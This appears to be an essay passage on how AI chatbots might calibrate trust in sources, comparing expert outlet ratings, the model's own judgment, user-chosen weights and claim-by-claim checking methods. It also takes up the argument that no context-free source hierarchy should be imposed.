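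Outlet ratings measure several things besides accuracy, so a developer can't treat them as the probability that a claim is true. But researchers could check a sample of claims from outlets at each score and count how many are true. They might find that for outlets scoring 70, 85% of claims about council meetings are true but only 60% of claims about local history are. The developer would still need another method for the many sites and forum posters without ratings.

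The case for relying on the model's own judgment is that the model can consider the outlet, the claim and its own knowledge together. Always adopting the answers of a source that is right 70% of the time would improve a model that is right 40% of the time but harm one that is right 95% of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if a model's way of using a source doesn't adapt to the source's actual reliability, no rule for consulting it based on the source alone is best at every level of the model's competence. The best rule combines an estimate of the source's reliability with a threshold that depends on how competent the model is.

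This result is an argument against applying expert ratings mechanically, but the ratings are still useful. A model needs an estimate of a source's reliability, and models' own ratings agree only moderately with those of experts. The model also needs an accurate estimate of its own competence, because an overconfident model would reject good sources on the subjects where it needs them most.

One advantage of letting users choose the weights is that they know their own needs. A historian may want to see every local report of the bridge's opening, while a nurse may want a chatbot to leave out preprints. Users may also distrust a developer's ratings for political reasons, and a setting would let them see and change weights that would otherwise be hidden. OpenAI already lets users and developers override many of the guidelines in its Model Spec.

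However, a user's preference doesn't change how often a source is right. If a user sets a partisan site's reliability to 100%, the chatbot's probabilities will be wrong whenever the site is wrong. Users can reasonably decide which sources to see, how much doubt to accept and when to search further. They have a weaker claim to set the probability that the bridge opened in 1931, unless they have information about the site that isn't available to the model.

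Some researchers check each claim against the available documents without ranking outlets. *ConflictScore* (2026) does this and treats all documents equally. Its best feature is fairness to individual claims, since it doesn't discount a careful report because the site is obscure or excuse a mistake because the newspaper is famous. In a small preliminary experiment, asking a model to assess the documents' trustworthiness before answering raised its score on a set of questions only from 85.03 to 85.19. Source ratings may therefore add little when the documents provide enough evidence, though one small experiment can't establish this.

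Claim-by-claim checking works less well when few documents discuss the claim. If the regional article is the only page about the bridge, the site's record is almost the only evidence of whether the article is right. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility without a ranking by measuring how similar each document is to the others, on the assumption that credible documents tend to agree. This could help with unfamiliar sites, but copied articles are the most similar, so the method needs a way to recognise copies. Otherwise, it will rate an error as more credible when many sites have reprinted it.

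Schuster and colleagues write that there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy that we should align models to". They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that a member of a marginalised group can be more credible than an official account. They also cite Hovland and Weiss's experiment, in which students trusted an individual, Oppenheimer, more than a newspaper, *Pravda*. Most of the models in Schuster and colleagues' own experiment preferred newspapers to individuals.

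The warning applies to any list that ranks all newspapers above all individuals, whoever writes it, but not to estimating how often a particular source is right about a particular kind of claim, which calibration requires. Researchers could give the same model expert ratings, its own ratings or no ratings, and compare the Brier scores on the same checked claims. People with different politics would probably accept a public register as the authority on when a bridge opened, but they would agree much less often on who should check a claim about the effects of immigration. On such subjects, whoever chooses the fact-checkers also influences which sources appear reliable.
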